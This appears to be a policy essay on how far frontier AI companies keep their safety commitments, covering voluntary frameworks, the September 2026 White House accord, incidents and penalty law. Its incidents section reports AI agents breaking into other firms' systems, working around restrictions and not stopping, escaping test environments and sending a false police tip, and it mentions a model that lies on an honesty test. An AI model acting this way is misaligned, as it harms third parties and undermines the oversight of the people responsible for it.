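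Google's case is less serious. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that Google had done further tests and found it safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Google has not confirmed it, but users seem to have had a new frontier model for seven days before they could read about its risks.

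xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The Midas Project campaigns on this subject and looks for failures, so its cases don't show how often companies follow their frameworks. But the evidence comes largely from the companies' own documents. None of the three companies admitted breaking a promise, and each decided that the rule did not cover the model it wanted to release.

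The Midas Project could easily catch xAI because xAI had published both a numerical commitment and a test score. A company that had promised only to "take honesty seriously" could have released the same model without embarrassment. Outside scrutiny therefore gives companies reason to make vaguer promises as well as to keep precise ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further than the other frameworks by committing the company to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026.

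Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If testers had found a model dangerous, the company could have had to stop work while its competitors carried on, so the testers had a strong reason not to find danger. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

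Karnofsky's argument has some merit, because a test is of little use if the testers cannot accept one of its results, and a company that no longer has to stop may report danger more frankly. But the same argument would justify dropping any safety promise with serious consequences for the company, since every such promise gives it a reason to misjudge the danger. Having someone outside the company run the tests could also reduce this pressure.

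Kaplan's reason is the familiar one that a company may lose its market if it alone keeps to a costly standard. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept the loss. A company morally committed to safety might also see no point in a pause that only let less careful rivals take the lead.

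Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same month as it refused the Pentagon's terms. The argument about rivals also applied to the refusal, yet Anthropic kept its two limits. One explanation is that losing a customer, even the government, costs less than halting the development of new models, and a company may be committed enough to accept the first loss but not the second. The two promises also do different kinds of good. A pause is mainly useful if it delays the danger, which one company can hardly do alone, while refusing to help with mass surveillance keeps a company from doing wrong even if another takes over the work. Someone who thinks this way could sincerely make both decisions, so the rewrite is evidence that Anthropic's commitment is limited, but poor evidence that the company has no commitment.

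For anyone who had relied on the policy, Anthropic's reason for removing its most demanding safety promise matters less than how easily it could do so, by publishing a new version.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to:

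- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

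The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

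*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set their own deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

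The conditions under which older industries have policed themselves successfully give a way to judge the accord.

| Condition | Does the Joint Commitment meet it? |
|---|---|
| A failure at one company badly damages the others, and they are few enough to watch one another | Partly. There are six signatories, and the incidents at some of them led to calls for rules on all |
| Every company that could cause the harm takes part, and leaving is costly | No. Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are absent, and leaving costs only embarrassment |
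| The rules set results that an outsider can measure | Barely. Keeping models from hacking other systems is a result, and the rest is procedure |
| Inspectors are competent, see what they need and do not lose income by reporting failure | Doubtful. Each company hires its own auditor |
| An outsider can impose a penalty larger than the gain from a breach | No |
| Government inspectors keep watching the signatories | Partly. A government task force meets the companies and asks for reports of incidents, but has no inspectors of its own in them |
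| A company can afford the standard without losing its market | Yes, since nobody has to slow down |
| Members can revise the rules | Yes. The companies agreed to meet regularly on standards |

The accord best meets the conditions that burden the companies least. Its audits may prove as weak as the outside certification of Responsible Care. An auditor can confirm that an AI company's monitoring team and board committee exist and meet without learning whether its next model is safe to release. The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, might come to back the auditors as the nuclear regulator backs its industry's institute, but in early December it was still unknown whether a company that missed its deadlines would face any consequence. One of the task force's vice-chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic, so a company might reasonably wonder whether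 he would judge its safety record separately from its willingness to supply the military.

The accord may also reduce support for a law, as modest voluntary codes did in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump opposed federal legislation and could now cite the accord. The signatories agreed, however, that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law.

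Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Duball quotes a harsher critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

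#### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, agreed on ten principles at Buckingham Palace. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), King Charles had invited technology leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and confidential talks followed. The signatories agreed that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans should stay in control of it, and that its benefits should be shared fairly. LaCasse could not establish whether the principles are binding (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

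The principles meet almost none of the conditions for self-regulation apart from wider membership. The foundation that ran the talks said it did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles could still be useful as aspirational talk if an engineer who objects to a project can quote them to a manager. But Google's employees had a much more specific text to quote in 2018, and managers replaced it seven years later.

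### Whether outsiders could see a breach

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how outsiders learn that a company has broken a commitment.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The *New York Times* reported on 29 September, the day of the White House signing, that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. According to Duball's account of the report, which drew on company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without proper security checks. Basu writes that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

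People in large companies warn about many things, and journalists have little reason to look up the warnings that came to nothing, so the emails do not prove that a careful executive would have acted differently. They do show that staff had worries that customers, investors and officials could not have known about before the attack. The public learned of them afterwards only because somebody let a newspaper see the emails.

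On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, some of them belonging to American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In another, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the incident "unacceptable".

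Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its disclosure is some evidence of commitment, because the company published what outsiders had mostly missed. The Philadelphia police, for example, were unlikely to trace one piece of spam to an AI company's test. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong legal reason to reveal its risks. And it could not count on secrecy, because government agencies keep records of who visits their websites.

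The two-month delay suggests that good motives are not enough to keep a safety commitment. Anthropic apparently did not know in July what its model had done. A company can sincerely promise that its models will stay inside their test environments and break the promise without noticing, because the models act faster and in more places than its staff can check. DuPont's managers avoided finding out what C8 did to their neighbours, whereas Anthropic seems to have lacked the means to find out in time. That difference matters little to the owner of the website.

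In its first action, prompted by the visa incident, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A duty to report is useful only for incidents that a company detects, so it works best alongside an auditor who can read the logs. Without an auditor, it may even give a careless company an advantage over one that searches its records thoroughly and finds more to report.

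Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were third parties in these cases, so they had to rely on publicity or the courts. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

### What the law already requires

Frontier AI companies face some binding rules. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act contains a similar duty. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on comparable obligations under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is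 higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

These laws differ greatly in how much a breach could cost. Gallagher notes that SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation when Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company earned $1 million in less than half an hour. A penalty of three per cent of annual revenue would be about $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

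Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $50 million, and that the company would lose no customers over the breach. In the condition p(L + F) > G, the gain G is then $50 million and the lost trade L is zero. With a fine F of $1 million, a company that cares only about money will skip the safeguard even if it is certain to be caught. With a fine of $600 million, it will comply if it thinks the chance of being caught and fined that much is above one in twelve. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum fine, so the real threshold is higher.

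Its first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers tests inside a company. If they are right, European law does not apply to the internal testing during which these incidents occurred.

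Another weakness of the American state laws is that they encourage companies to promise little, because a company must follow the framework it publishes but decides what to put in it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic then weakened without any legal consequence. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to keep extra promises out of the legal document, because a court could enforce them.

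Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks SB 53 is better for prescribing so little, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, and proposes financial accounting as a model. In the United States, an expert body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight, and no listed company writes the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested something similar for AI, in which governments would set the results they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to test for them.

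Federal policy was moving the other way in 2026. In March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. In August it agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary scheme for testing models but kept the rules private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Outsiders therefore cannot hold the companies to those rules. The Cato Institute usually prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation, but Londoño argued in *Cato’s Londoño* that a voluntary, unpublished scheme would reassure nobody.

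The centre-left think tank Third Way wants testing of AI models to be compulsory. Its paper *Check Before Launch* accepts that most developers are responsible and cooperative, but doubts that voluntary review will last. Under its proposal, a developer could not release a model that failed the compulsory review. This would give the government the kind of power over AI models that the nuclear regulator has over reactors. However, the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would struggle to use that power well with a budget of only $15 million.

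### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the companies say they want binding rules. In a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. It added that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI published the blueprint the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, while two members of Congress had a bipartisan AI bill in draft.

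Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in late November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

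Support for a law that also binds rivals can reflect moral commitment or self-interest. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is that large companies want rules that they can easily comply with and newcomers can't. A company with thousands of staff can spare fifty people to deal with government evaluators, but a start-up of forty can't. The smaller AI companies were already unhappy that the August testing rules were private.

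Whether a proposal amounts to regulatory capture depends on which companies it would burden most. Compulsory paperwork for every developer would favour the largest ones. Amodei's waiting period would delay whichever company had just made a big advance and give its rivals two or three months to catch up. Anthropic would be among the companies delayed most often, so the waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. The power to block training is harder to assess, because a company with friends in government could use it against a rival, though Anthropic had few such friends in Washington in November 2026.

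A company also risks little by calling for a law that nobody expects to pass. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress had reached no agreement. How a company and its leaders spend their money may be better evidence of what they want. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. They gave it as individuals, a year before the blueprint, and may have had other reasons, but the gift helped politicians who resist the kind of law that OpenAI says it wants. Calls for regulation will be stronger evidence in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and a bill has a better chance, because companies will then have to decide whether to support a particular text or lobby against its details.

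#### A delayed training run

Besides asking for rules, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

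The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, but a small effect makes sense because other companies keep training while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic's own researchers keep working.

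The delay can be a meaningful signal of commitment despite its small effect on the world, because six weeks is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. But Anthropic received a good deal of publicity for the decision, days before regulators in Brussels were due to act and while it was asking legislators to trust its advice. It also kept complete control of the delay, since it chose the length and can end it at any time, whereas the old Responsible Scaling Policy would have obliged it to stop under conditions fixed in advance.

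As an experiment, Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on more capable models. Amodei's proposed law would make every leading company wait four to six times as long.
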